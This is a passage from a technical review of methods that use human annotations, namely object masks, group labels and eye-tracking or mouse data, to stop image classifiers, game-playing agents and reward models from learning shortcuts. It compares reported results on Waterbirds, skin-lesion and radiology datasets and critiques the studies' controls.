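They conjecture that a network that has to select features will keep those that generalise best. The classification loss doesn't guarantee this. On Waterbirds-100, a patch of water predicts "waterbird" perfectly, so a network could discard the bird without increasing that loss. Yet with ConvNeXt-tiny, a fairly recent convolutional network, AIM raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 39.6% to between 73.6% and 78.1%, depending on the settings. Since the labels can't account for that gain, it probably comes from what the network had learned in pretraining on ImageNet,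 or from the limit on the area it may keep. With ResNet-101, an older network, AIM raised worst-group accuracy only from 36.5% to at most 38.8%.

AIM's heat maps don't track these gains closely. In one ConvNeXt version, the share of attribution on the bird in Waterbirds-100 stayed at 57.2% while worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 77.1%. On Waterbirds-95, the same version's share fell from 68.3% to 63.0%, so a developer who selected models by their heat maps would have rejected it even though worst-group accuracy improved by nine points.

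*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) applies a similar idea to transformers, also using only image labels.

### Scores on Waterbirds

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, starting with the methods that need the most information. BAP, from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), uses outlines of the birds to train representations that ignore the background. *SAGE* (2026) reports the score for Correct-n-Contrast, another two-stage method that starts from a first model's predictions.

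| Method | Information besides class labels | Waterbirds-95 | Waterbirds-100 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | Outlines of objects | – | Over 90 | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* |
| Energy loss | Boxes for 1% of images | – | 56.1 | Rao and colleagues |
| GALS, ResNet-50 | A sentence | 76.5 | 56.7 | Alshami and colleagues |
| SCER | Group labels, training | 91.2 | – | Park and colleagues |
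| Group DRO | Group labels, training | 78.6 | – | Park and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Group labels, training | 82.2 | 27.6 | *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* |
| Group DRO | Group labels, training | 89.9 | – | *SAGE* |
| Group DRO, ResNet-50 | Group labels, training | 91.4 | – | Alshami and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels, validation (also used to train) | 92.9 | – | *SAGE* |
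| Correct-n-Contrast | Group labels, validation | 88.5 | – | *SAGE* |
| AIM, ConvNeXt-tiny | None | 90.7–92.7 | 73.6–78.1 | Alshami and colleagues |
| AIM, ResNet-50 | None | 76.0–77.3 | 40.1–52.2 | Alshami and colleagues |
| Ordinary training, ConvNeXt-tiny | None | 81.6 | 39.6 | Alshami and colleagues |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | None | 71.1 | 41.3 | Alshami and colleagues |

(The figure of 27.6% for Group DRO comes from a training set without the two mismatched groups, which is nearly the same thing as Waterbirds-100.)

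Group DRO's scores on Waterbirds-95 range from 78.6% to 91.4%. This range is wider than most gaps between methods, so beating another paper's Group DRO score by two or three points is weak evidence that a method is better.

The network matters about as much as the training method. ConvNeXt-tiny with ordinary training beats ResNet-50 with GALS on Waterbirds-95. Alshami and colleagues list AIM's best scores, which come from ConvNeXt-tiny, beside GALS and Group DRO scores from ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, AIM is about level with GALS on Waterbirds-95 and at least 14 points behind Group DRO. Group labels therefore still look like the safer choice when they are available and the data contain some mismatched images.

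### Supervision through model selection

Methods that train without group labels may still need them for choosing settings, such as how long to train the first model in Just Train Twice. Developers usually choose these settings by accuracy on validation data. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels for that data. Average accuracy does not, but it favours models that rely on the spurious cue if the validation data contains the same cue.

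Recent papers are more open about which methods use group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) marks whether each method uses them in training, validation or both. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining as supervised by validation groups rather than as unsupervised.

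Validation data can reveal which cue is spurious even without group labels. In the usual Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background scores badly even on average. Building such a set requires knowing the cue. Rao and colleagues avoided this on Waterbirds-100 by using validation images with the same perfect correlation between bird type and background as the training images.

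AIM is harder to classify. Alshami and colleagues list a validation set split off from the training data, but they also describe a balanced one. If they used the balanced set to choose settings, AIM relied on more information than its description as annotation-free suggests. They also added the limit on the kept area specifically for datasets with misleading backgrounds, because it improved performance there, so a developer who didn't suspect the background would have had no reason to add it.

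Mask-based methods have had the same kind of help. Heo and colleagues and Friedrich and colleagues both chose their settings using images in which the cue no longer predicted the right label.

A fair comparison should give every method the same validation data and include last-layer retraining. Last-layer retraining uses the validation group labels in training, and in *SAGE* it scores 4.4 points higher than Correct-n-Contrast, which uses them only to choose settings. A developer who has such labels should have a good reason not to train on them.

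### Masks against group labels

Heo and colleagues compared Group DRO, which uses group labels, with RRR, which uses a mask for every example. On their difficult version of Decoy MNIST, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 28.1%, against 46.2% for RRR. On the sugar beet leaves, Group DRO reached 58.0% and RRR reached 68.2%. They call the comparison unfair to Group DRO because the masks give more information than group labels.

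A more basic problem with the comparison is that the groups in these two datasets were the labels, so every training image in a group had the cue that went with its label. Giving more weight to images of the digit 7 can't teach a network to ignore the colour that accompanies every 7. Group DRO had no group in which the shortcut failed, so it could do little more than even out the accuracy between classes. The score on the digits is also in doubt because of the apparent mix-up with RRR's figures mentioned earlier. The experiment shows that masks can help where group labels carry no information about the cue, but not which method is better when masks and group labels are both informative.

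Group methods need some training examples in which the cue doesn't match the label. Without the two mismatched groups, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Park and colleagues found a similar decline on coloured digits as such examples became rarer. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 70.7% when the colour matched the label in 95% of the images to 38.7% when it matched in 99%. SCER's fell less, from 72.8% to 56.0%. When Park and colleagues removed one group from the training data, SCER reached 59.6%, Group DRO 44.1% and ordinary training 9.7%. SCER could still use the remaining groups to estimate how the network encodes colour.

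Masks don't need training examples that break the spurious pattern. RRR stopped a model from relying on the squares in Decoy MNIST even though every training image had one. This is why Heo and colleagues prefer masks for medical imaging, where a hospital may have no patients who break the pattern. But someone must know what the cue is, and it must be in a different place from the core features.

Masks are poorly suited to the celebrity faces, where gender is the cue for blond hair. An annotator could mask the face, but the length and style of the hair also suggest gender, and the model needs the hair to judge its colour. Group labels avoid this difficulty. *SAGE* and Park and colleagues both report a worst-group accuracy of about 89% for Group DRO on this dataset, whereas ordinary training reached 62.6% in Park and colleagues' comparison.

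A developer who can find a few hundred examples that break the pattern should therefore probably label those before making masks. The labeled examples can be used to retrain the last layer, choose settings and test the final model. Masks make more sense when there are almost no such examples, or when the cue is easy to outline automatically.

### Masks made by other models

Segmentation software, which divides an image into objects and regions, can produce masks without an annotator. These masks can work very well when the cue is the whole background. BAP stays above 90% on Waterbirds-100, where most methods in the table do badly. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* also uses machine-made outlines to put objects on new backgrounds, much as CAIPI's counterexamples replace a marked component. But Waterbirds is an easy case, because each picture has one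 obvious object and everything else is irrelevant.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, tested machine-made masks on less tidy photographs. They used eight datasets: four collections of everyday objects, and pictures of wild animals from four camera locations. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model, outlined regions in each image, and training pushed the classifier's Grad-CAM maps towards those regions. The table compares test accuracy without guidance, with SAM's regions, with image brightness as a mask, and with masks from ALIGN, their proposed method.

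| Dataset | No guidance | SAM | Brightness | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.6% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| LabelMe | 80.3% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| Caltech101 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SUN09 | 81.8% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Camera location 38 | 77.4% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| Camera location 43 | 74.9% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Camera location 46 | 74.0% | 73.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
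| Camera location 100 | 88.4% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

SAM's masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets. Hong and colleagues write that external masks improve performance, but that is true of only some of the results. Brightness doesn't identify objects, yet it also gave higher accuracy than SAM's masks on six of the eight. Many of these differences are small, and the table doesn't report the spread between runs, so the results don't establish that SAM's masks are worse than brightness. They do show that a mask from a capable segmentation model doesn't guarantee an improvement.

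Hong and colleagues found that SAM sometimes picked out the surroundings instead of the object, broke the object into fragments, or returned almost nothing. SAM divides up a picture without information about what the classifier is supposed to recognise. If it marks only a fragment, the classifier has to ignore other relevant parts of the object and loses information. These test images also came from the same sources as the training images, so the background still helps to classify them. Lower accuracy could therefore partly reflect the loss of a useful shortcut, as with the sugar beet leaves.

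ALIGN trains its own mask generator alongside the classifier. The generator looks for a region $M$ that makes the classifier confident when it sees only that region and unsure when it sees only the rest. It does so by pushing the difference

$$f_y(x \odot M) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M)\big)$$

towards 1, where $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $M$ is close to 1 for the pixels to keep. Further penalties keep the region small and smooth. The classifier then trains to match its heat maps to these regions.

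ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 tests in which Hong and colleagues trained five methods on one collection of everyday objects and tested them on another. However, ALIGN's mask generator learns from the classifier it is meant to correct. If the classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, the water is the region that makes it most confident, and ALIGN will train it to rely on the water. A person who marks the water as irrelevant adds information that the classifier and its training labels don't contain.

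## Eye-tracking data as supervision

Eye tracking is another possible source of annotations. A tracker records where people's eyes rest while they read an X-ray, drive or play a game, and training encourages the model to attend to the same places. This only helps if people look at the features that matter for the task.

### From fixations to a gaze map

The eyes alternate between fixations, when they pause and take in detail, and saccades, which are quick jumps between fixations. After a short calibration, an eye tracker estimates the point of gaze many times a second. Software discards the saccades and blurs each fixation into a blob, because the tracker is slightly inaccurate and the eye sees a small area sharply rather than a single point. It then adds the blobs together to make a gaze map.

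In moving scenes, people also act on things they looked at a moment ago. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, therefore combine the gaze from neighbouring frames of a video game:

$$\bar{g}_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\big([x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}],\; \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|} I\big).$$

Each term is a Gaussian blob centred on the gaze point $(x_{i+j}, y_{i+j})$, and the sum is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.7$, gaze from three frames away gets about a third of the current frame's weight, and $\beta = 0.99$ makes its blob slightly wider. The sum includes later frames because people often look at objects that are about to matter. The blobs are coarse. With $\gamma = 15$, the span within one standard deviation of the centre is 30 pixels wide, in an image only 84 pixels wide.

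### Three ways to train on gaze

The most direct use is a loss that compares the gaze map with a map from the model. If $G_c$ is the share of gaze in cell $c$ and $M_c$ the model's share, a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(G \,\|\, M) = \sum_c G_c \ln\frac{G_c}{M_c},$$

which is zero when the maps match. Take a horse photograph with a source tag, divided into four cells. The table compares a person's gaze with three models. Its last column shows what a mask on the tag would penalise, using the squared share of the map that falls there.

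| Map | Head | Body | Tag | Sky | Divergence | Squared error | Mask on tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's gaze | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Model using mostly the tag | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.24 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Model using mostly the body | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.003 |
| Model using horse and tag | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

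Both matching losses rate the model that recognises the horse by its body almost as badly as the one that goes by the tag. They favour the last model, even though over a third of its map lies on the tag. The mask penalty ranks the body model first. A matching loss penalises every departure from the person's pattern of looking, and using a shortcut is only one such departure. (HINT has the same weakness, since it also matches a complete map.)

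The choice of model map matters too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues average the absolute activations of the last convolutional layer at each position. Like attention weights, these activations don't measure how much a position affects the output. The researchers also rescale the model's map to sum to 1, while the gaze map has a maximum of 1. If the gaze map is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the closest the model can get is 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 and 0, which exaggerates the peak relative to the other values.

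A second approach uses the gaze map to mask the input. Attention-guided imitation learning (AGIL), a 2018 method for game-playing agents, has one branch that takes the whole frame and another that takes the frame multiplied by the gaze map. It needs a gaze map during play as well as during training, so a person or a gaze-predicting model must supply one.

The third approach makes gaze prediction an extra task. GRIL, a method for flying drones, predicts the expert's action and gaze point together. However, a network can learn where an expert would look and still base its action on some other cue.

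Gaze methods need controls like the random masks described earlier. One control is to train the model on shuffled gaze, giving each image another image's gaze map. A second is to use the same central blob for every image, since photographers usually put the subject in the centre and people tend to look there. Training on real gaze has to outperform both controls before the improvement can be attributed to where a person looked in a particular image.

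### Photographs and mouse input

Two of the best-known collections of "human attention" for photographs contain no eye movements. One is VQA-HAT, which was among the datasets used to test VisFIS. To collect it, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred picture with a question and had them sharpen the regions they needed to answer it. Das and colleagues found that the attention maps of the question-answering models of the time did not seem to cover the same regions.

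The other collection is ClickMe, which Linsley and colleagues introduced in 2019. A player uses the mouse to reveal the parts of an image that matter for recognising it, while a neural network, VGG16, tries to name the object from those parts. In an earlier version, Clicktionary, both players were people. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet images and Clicktionary only 200, but Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. ClickMe players may also have learned to reveal whatever VGG16 responds to, including its shortcuts.

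Fel and colleagues compared ClickMe maps with the input gradients of 84 networks. They scored each network by its rank correlation with the maps, divided by the agreement between groups of people. The highest-scoring network reached 38%, while the most accurate one, with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, reached only 22%. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the average of all ClickMe maps, which is close to a centred blob.

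They then trained networks to match the maps, with a method they call the neural harmonizer. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \Big\lVert z\big(P_i(\nabla_x f)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+ \Big\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the human map, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ the usual classification loss and $P_i$ a blurred, smaller copy of a map at scale $i$. The function $z$ rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only values above the mean. Using several scales means that a model isn't heavily penalised for being a few pixels off. Images without a human map contribute only to the classification loss.

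For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Half the networks beat the average map, so it must have scored below 38%, and the trained model had therefore learned much more than a preference for the centre. The accuracy gain is harder to explain. The main experiments include no training run with shuffled maps, and the test images come from the same source as the training images, so the gain doesn't show that the network relies less on shortcuts.

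A separate experiment gives better evidence that the harmonised transformer's behaviour changed. Fel and colleagues had 199 people decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's, although it wasn't trained on this task.

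### Radiologists' gaze

Several datasets pair X-rays with radiologists' gaze. The Eye Gaze dataset, published by Karargyris and colleagues in 2021, combines chest X-rays, gaze and diagnostic reports. They used it to train a network that predicts both the disease and the gaze. REFLACX also contains chest X-rays with gaze and dictated reports. Saab and colleagues (2021) recorded the gaze of three radiologists reading 1,170 images from a public dataset on collapsed lungs, 268 of them positive.

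Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, used Saab's recordings and collected gaze data from a radiologist with ten years' experience reading INbreast, a set of 410 mammograms. Their model, EG-ViT, divides each image into 14 by 14 patches and keeps only the 49 that received the most gaze. They compared this "scattered" mask with a single 7-by-7 block of patches around the gaze peak and with masks made from a network's own Grad-CAM maps. The table gives accuracy and AUC in per cent. For a two-class task, AUC is the chance that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one.

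| Mask | Mammograms, accuracy | Mammograms, AUC | Chest X-rays, accuracy | Chest X-rays, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 85.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| Grad-CAM, block | 83.1 | 90.4 | 82.0 | 57.7 |
| Grad-CAM, scattered | 83.1 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 64.2 |
| Gaze, block | 79.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 65.9 |
| Gaze, scattered | 92.8 | 94.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |

The Grad-CAM masks are a partial control. They hide as many patches as the gaze masks but did not raise accuracy on mammograms, so hiding patches cannot alone explain the ten-point gain. The gain is still uncertain because the mammogram figures are consistent with a test set of 83 images, where ten points is eight images. On the chest X-rays, gaze raised accuracy but not AUC, and a larger transformer without gaze had about the same accuracy as EG-ViT and a much higher AUC of 86.7%.

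A centred mask would have been an especially good control for the mammograms. Ma and colleagues cropped each test image that contained a mass to centre the mass, so a mask that kept only a fixed central block would usually have kept it. They also don't state in the main text whether they masked the test images with gaze. If they did, the model's input included information about where a radiologist had looked, which wouldn't be available if the model were used without a radiologist.

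EG-ViT's design doesn't rule out shortcuts either. To preserve context, it adds all the original patches back before the last layer, including the hidden ones, so a tag in the corner can still influence the diagnosis. To support the claim that gaze corrects shortcuts, the researchers inspected Grad-CAM maps for all 410 mammograms, which must include training images, and judged that 264 maps had clearly improved. They did not test the model on images from another hospital or remove a suspected cue. Adebayo and colleagues' results show that a heat map is weak evidence of what a model relies on.

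*Follow My Eye* (2022) uses a matching loss instead of a mask and reports better classification with gaze for all three networks it tested. In one run, 100 gaze maps were enough to help a network trained on 400 images. That would mean the method needs fairly little gaze data, but the paper's control was to switch the loss off, which is weaker than shuffling the gaze. Ma and colleagues reran the method with three networks on their two datasets, and accuracy rose in only three of the six comparisons.

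### Games and driving

An imitation agent learns to choose the action an expert took in the same situation. Causal confusion occurs when the agent relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. For example, an agent whose input includes a car's dashboard may learn to brake when the brake light is on, because the light was on whenever the expert braked.

Atari-HEAD, a dataset released in 2020, contains gameplay and gaze recordings of people playing Atari games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that agents trained on it by ordinary imitation played poorly, and suspected that the players had not been good enough. They therefore collected their own dataset, with 1,160 minutes of play across 15 games. They told players to look only at the screen, and discarded episodes in which a player was distracted or did badly.

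The experiments used agents trained on normal frames and on frames with an added indicator of the player's previous action. An agent can predict the next action from this indicator without using the rest of the frame. GABRIL adds the squared difference between the gaze map and the activation map to the imitation loss. The table shows the average gain in score over ordinary imitation across the 15 games, with eight trained agents per game and method.

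| Method | Use of gaze | Normal games | With indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input channel | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Masks one branch of the input | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Contrastive | Blurs looked-at or ignored regions | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| CGL | Penalises ignoring looked-at regions | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GRIL | Second prediction task | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | Controls which activations training drops | 9.6% | 17.9% |
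| OREO | None; hides objects at random | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | Matching loss | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with GMD | Both | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The 179% improvement claimed in the abstract is GABRIL's gain relative to the gains of other methods, not an increase in game score. In the normal games, GABRIL does no better than OREO, which uses no gaze data. It outperforms OREO when the indicator is present, as one would expect if gaze helps against causal confusion.

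But GABRIL doesn't remove the problem. The indicator lowered scores by an average of 30% with ordinary imitation and 22% with GABRIL, as calculated from the published scores. GABRIL's agents scored lower with the indicator than without it in 14 of the 15 games. The study also didn't test shuffled gaze or a centred blob. A penalty that concentrates activity in one broad area might weaken the effect of a small indicator elsewhere on the screen, regardless of where people looked.

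Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that gaze can make an agent robust, but only under very strong assumptions. The expert's gaze must not depend on the misleading features, and the gaze map alone must be enough to reconstruct everything the network has encoded. They acknowledge that experts get distracted, and that an agent that encoded only gaze would lose information it needs to play.

GABRIL was also tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 200 demonstrations of 10 driving tasks. It improved on ordinary imitation learning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because only one model was trained per method.

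### Gaze and language models

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, gave reward models extra inputs describing how long a reader would look at each word. Two smaller models, trained on existing eye-tracking data, predicted these times from the text, so the study didn't record anyone's eyes.

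The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response people preferred, first without gaze inputs and then with the best variant that used them. OASST1 and HelpSteer2 are sets of rated responses, and RewardBench is a separate benchmark.

| Base model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% | 46.9% → 58.4% |
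| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

The paper reports the last Mistral gain as 46.9%, but that model started out below chance. The gains on the other two sets are smaller but more consistent, though it isn't clear that they come from gaze. The predicted reading times are calculated from the same text the reward model sees, so they add no information about what a particular reader noticed. They may add general knowledge about reading, or the extra layers that process them may make training easier. The main experiments include no control that replaces the reading times with random numbers or word lengths.

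A later study makes the gaze explanation less convincing. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of responses from OASST1. People spent more time per word on the rejected responses. One of the gaze predictors from the reward-model study reproduced part of this difference across all pairs. For pairs where all three readers agreed, the difference was still significant in real gaze but not in the predictor's output.

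Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected real gaze data through webcams. Their data include 59 crowd workers who asked language models about topics of their choice while the website recorded their gaze and mouse movements. The researchers then predicted which of two responses a worker preferred. They used these predictions to train eight small language models, and another model scored the improvement on a 10-point scale.

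| Inputs to the preference predictor | Accuracy | Improvement in responses |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The abstract reports 64% accuracy alongside a nearly tripled improvement, but the accuracy comes from the predictor that uses both signals and the improvement from the one that leaves gaze out. Adding gaze made the trained models worse, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the predictor had fitted noise in the webcam data. The accuracies in the last three rows are also probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test examples. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%. These features mostly measure how long and how far someone read, which helps predict what a person liked but doesn't show which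 words a language model should rely on.

### Do people look at what matters?

People look longer at text for different reasons. In Chang and colleagues' study, workers tended to spend more time on the response they liked, while readers of OASST1 responses spent more time per word on the one they rejected. These measures differ, since a person can read more of a good response but spend longer on each word of a bad one. But a loss that treats all looking as a sign of importance handles interest and confusion the same way.

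Some gaze reflects screen layout and reading habits. Chang and colleagues found that people looked mostly at the opening words of the right-hand response but at the top middle of the left-hand one. In OASST1 responses, people spent more time reading longer words (correlation 0.43). A model trained on such data could learn to favour long words or a certain part of the screen.

People also look at things to rule them out. A radiologist has to examine healthy tissue to know it is healthy, and may read a hospital's tag to check which side of the body an image shows. Both would appear on the gaze map, so the tag would count as relevant even though the same radiologist would mark it as irrelevant if asked.

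People also take in some things without looking straight at them, so a lack of fixations on an area doesn't mean they judged it irrelevant. The OASST1 readers never fixated on about half of the words. They may have skipped some text, but readers usually take in many short or predictable words from the corner of the eye. Experts seem to rely on peripheral vision more than novices do. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which experienced radiologists took in a larger area at a glance and found abnormalities quickly.

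Experts differ in how they look at images. Of the studies that Ma and colleagues review, one describes experts' search as more spread out than novices', and another describes it as more systematic. In Ma and colleagues' own experiments, mammogram accuracy was lower with their block mask than with no mask, which they attribute to the radiologist's personal reading habits. Because one radiologist supplied all the mammogram gaze data, nobody can separate those habits from what the images require.

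### Gaze or deliberate marks

None of these studies trained the same model once on gaze and once on deliberate marks, so they offer no direct comparison of accuracy. The effort involved is easier to compare. Marking rationales roughly doubled most annotators' working time in Zaidan and colleagues' study, while recording gaze takes little extra effort once the equipment is running. But Chang and colleagues had workers calibrate their webcams in every session, and still removed 24 of 83 workers after checking the quality of their data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call gaze "freely available" early in their paper but later concede that it can be expensive to collect. They found that gaze for 20% of the data was enough in two games, but those were the two normal games in which GABRIL had helped most.

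Gaze data is most useful when there are too many images to mark by hand and the relevant objects keep moving. At 10 to 20 frames a second, 1,160 minutes of play is 0.7 to 1.4 million frames. But for a known cue in a fixed place, marking it by hand takes less work and is more precise. If the previous-action indicator always appears in the same spot, for example, one mask covers it in every frame.

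## Skin-lesion classifiers

Four of the studies discussed so far also tested their methods on a shortcut that was already in the data, a coloured patch beside a benign skin lesion. The images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which publishes close-up photographs of skin lesions. In the data that Rieger and colleagues used, about half of the benign lesions have a sticking plaster or similar patch next to them, and none of the cancers do.

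The dataset has 19,372 benign lesions and 2,282 cancers, diagnosed from tissue samples or by expert consensus. A classifier can get about 9,700 images right by detecting a patch, without using the lesion. A missing patch is a weaker clue, since it raises the chance of cancer only from about 11% to 19%.

In a clinic, a classifier that relies on adhesive patches could call a cancer benign because there is a patch beside it, or suspect cancer in too many lesions without a patch. The first mistake is more dangerous, but ISIC has no cancers with patches, so its test images can show only the second.

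*Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) lists dark corners, rulers and air pockets as other possible cues in the images. Rieger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues on the association between surgical skin markings, which are ink lines drawn near a lesion, and a network's performance at recognising melanoma. Ink and air pockets can touch the lesion, which makes them harder to mask than a plaster.

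### Masks from a colour rule

Rieger and colleagues used software to find the patches. A standard segmentation method, SLIC, divided each image into regions of similar colour. The software then picked out regions whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone, for instance because they were much more saturated. This produced thousands of masks from a single human judgement that patches don't matter.

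They applied their CDEP penalty to VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained only its last layers. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
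| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP's gains were small but larger than the variation between runs. Leaving the patched images out of training achieved about half of those gains without any masks. This discards half of the benign images, but the dataset has plenty of them.

AUC depends only on how a network ranks images, so measuring it on images without patches may not reveal the shortcut at all. For example, a network might compute a cancer score from the lesion and subtract 3 whenever it detects a patch. It would subtract nothing from images without patches, so it would rank them exactly as a network with no shortcut would. CDEP's higher AUC on these images suggests that the network learned more about lesions, but it doesn't measure how much the network still relied on patches. Grad-CAM maps, which the training did not penalise, did show less attribution on patches.

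RRR's poor result is hard to interpret because the method needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for good settings. The absolute figures are also uncertain. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes what appears to be the same experiment but reports an AUC of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.73 for CDEP on images without patches. The difference between the two accounts' figures is larger than the gain from the penalty.

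### Better heat maps, same accuracy

Friedrich and colleagues trained VGG16 on the ISIC 2019 data and removed all images with patches from the test set. The table shows test accuracy and the wrong-reason scores for the patch.

| Training | Accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| RRR | 88.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| RRR-G | 88.4% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
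| RBR | 80.3% | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% |
| CDEP | 87.9% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |
| HINT | 87.7% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% |
| Counterexamples | 87.5% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

No method raised accuracy, although 16 of the 18 wrong-reason scores fell. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the corrections are useful. RRR-G is the best evidence for this, since it nearly halved the score even under LIME. For most of the other methods, the LIME score barely changed.

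Plain accuracy may also hide a change in the kinds of errors a network makes. In Rieger and colleagues' data, about 81% of the lesions without patches are benign, so a classifier that labeled all of them benign would be right about 81% of the time. If Friedrich and colleagues' test set has a similar mix, a network could miss more cancers, raise fewer false alarms and still score 88%.

Unmarked cues, such as the dark corners in an RRR network's heat map, are another possible reason accuracy did not improve. HINT's map of the same image concentrated more on the lesion. Dark corners may occur in both the training and test images, in which case relying on them would not lower test accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that the data held further cues and ran their remaining experiments only on the digits and clothing.

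### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

Heo and colleagues reported accuracy separately for benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions with one, and cancers. They trained a smaller network with no pretraining. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average of the accuracies on cancers and on benign lesions without a patch. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer | Worst group | Average without patches |
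|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 55.9 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| RRR | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 62.3 | 97.8 | 71.0 | 55.2 | 66.7 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 64.4 | 68.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 64.2 | 68.1 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 65.2 | 67.8 |
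| PGD-Ex with RRR | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

(Heo and colleagues took the worst group in each run before averaging, so that column can be lower than all three group averages.)

With RRR, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose by 11 points, but accuracy on cancers fell by 16. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions without patches, 100 of them cancers. The ordinary network would miss about 20 cancers and raise about 397 false alarms, while the RRR network would miss about 37 and raise about 296. Few doctors would accept sending 16 or 17 more patients home with an undetected cancer to spare about 100 others an unnecessary referral or biopsy.

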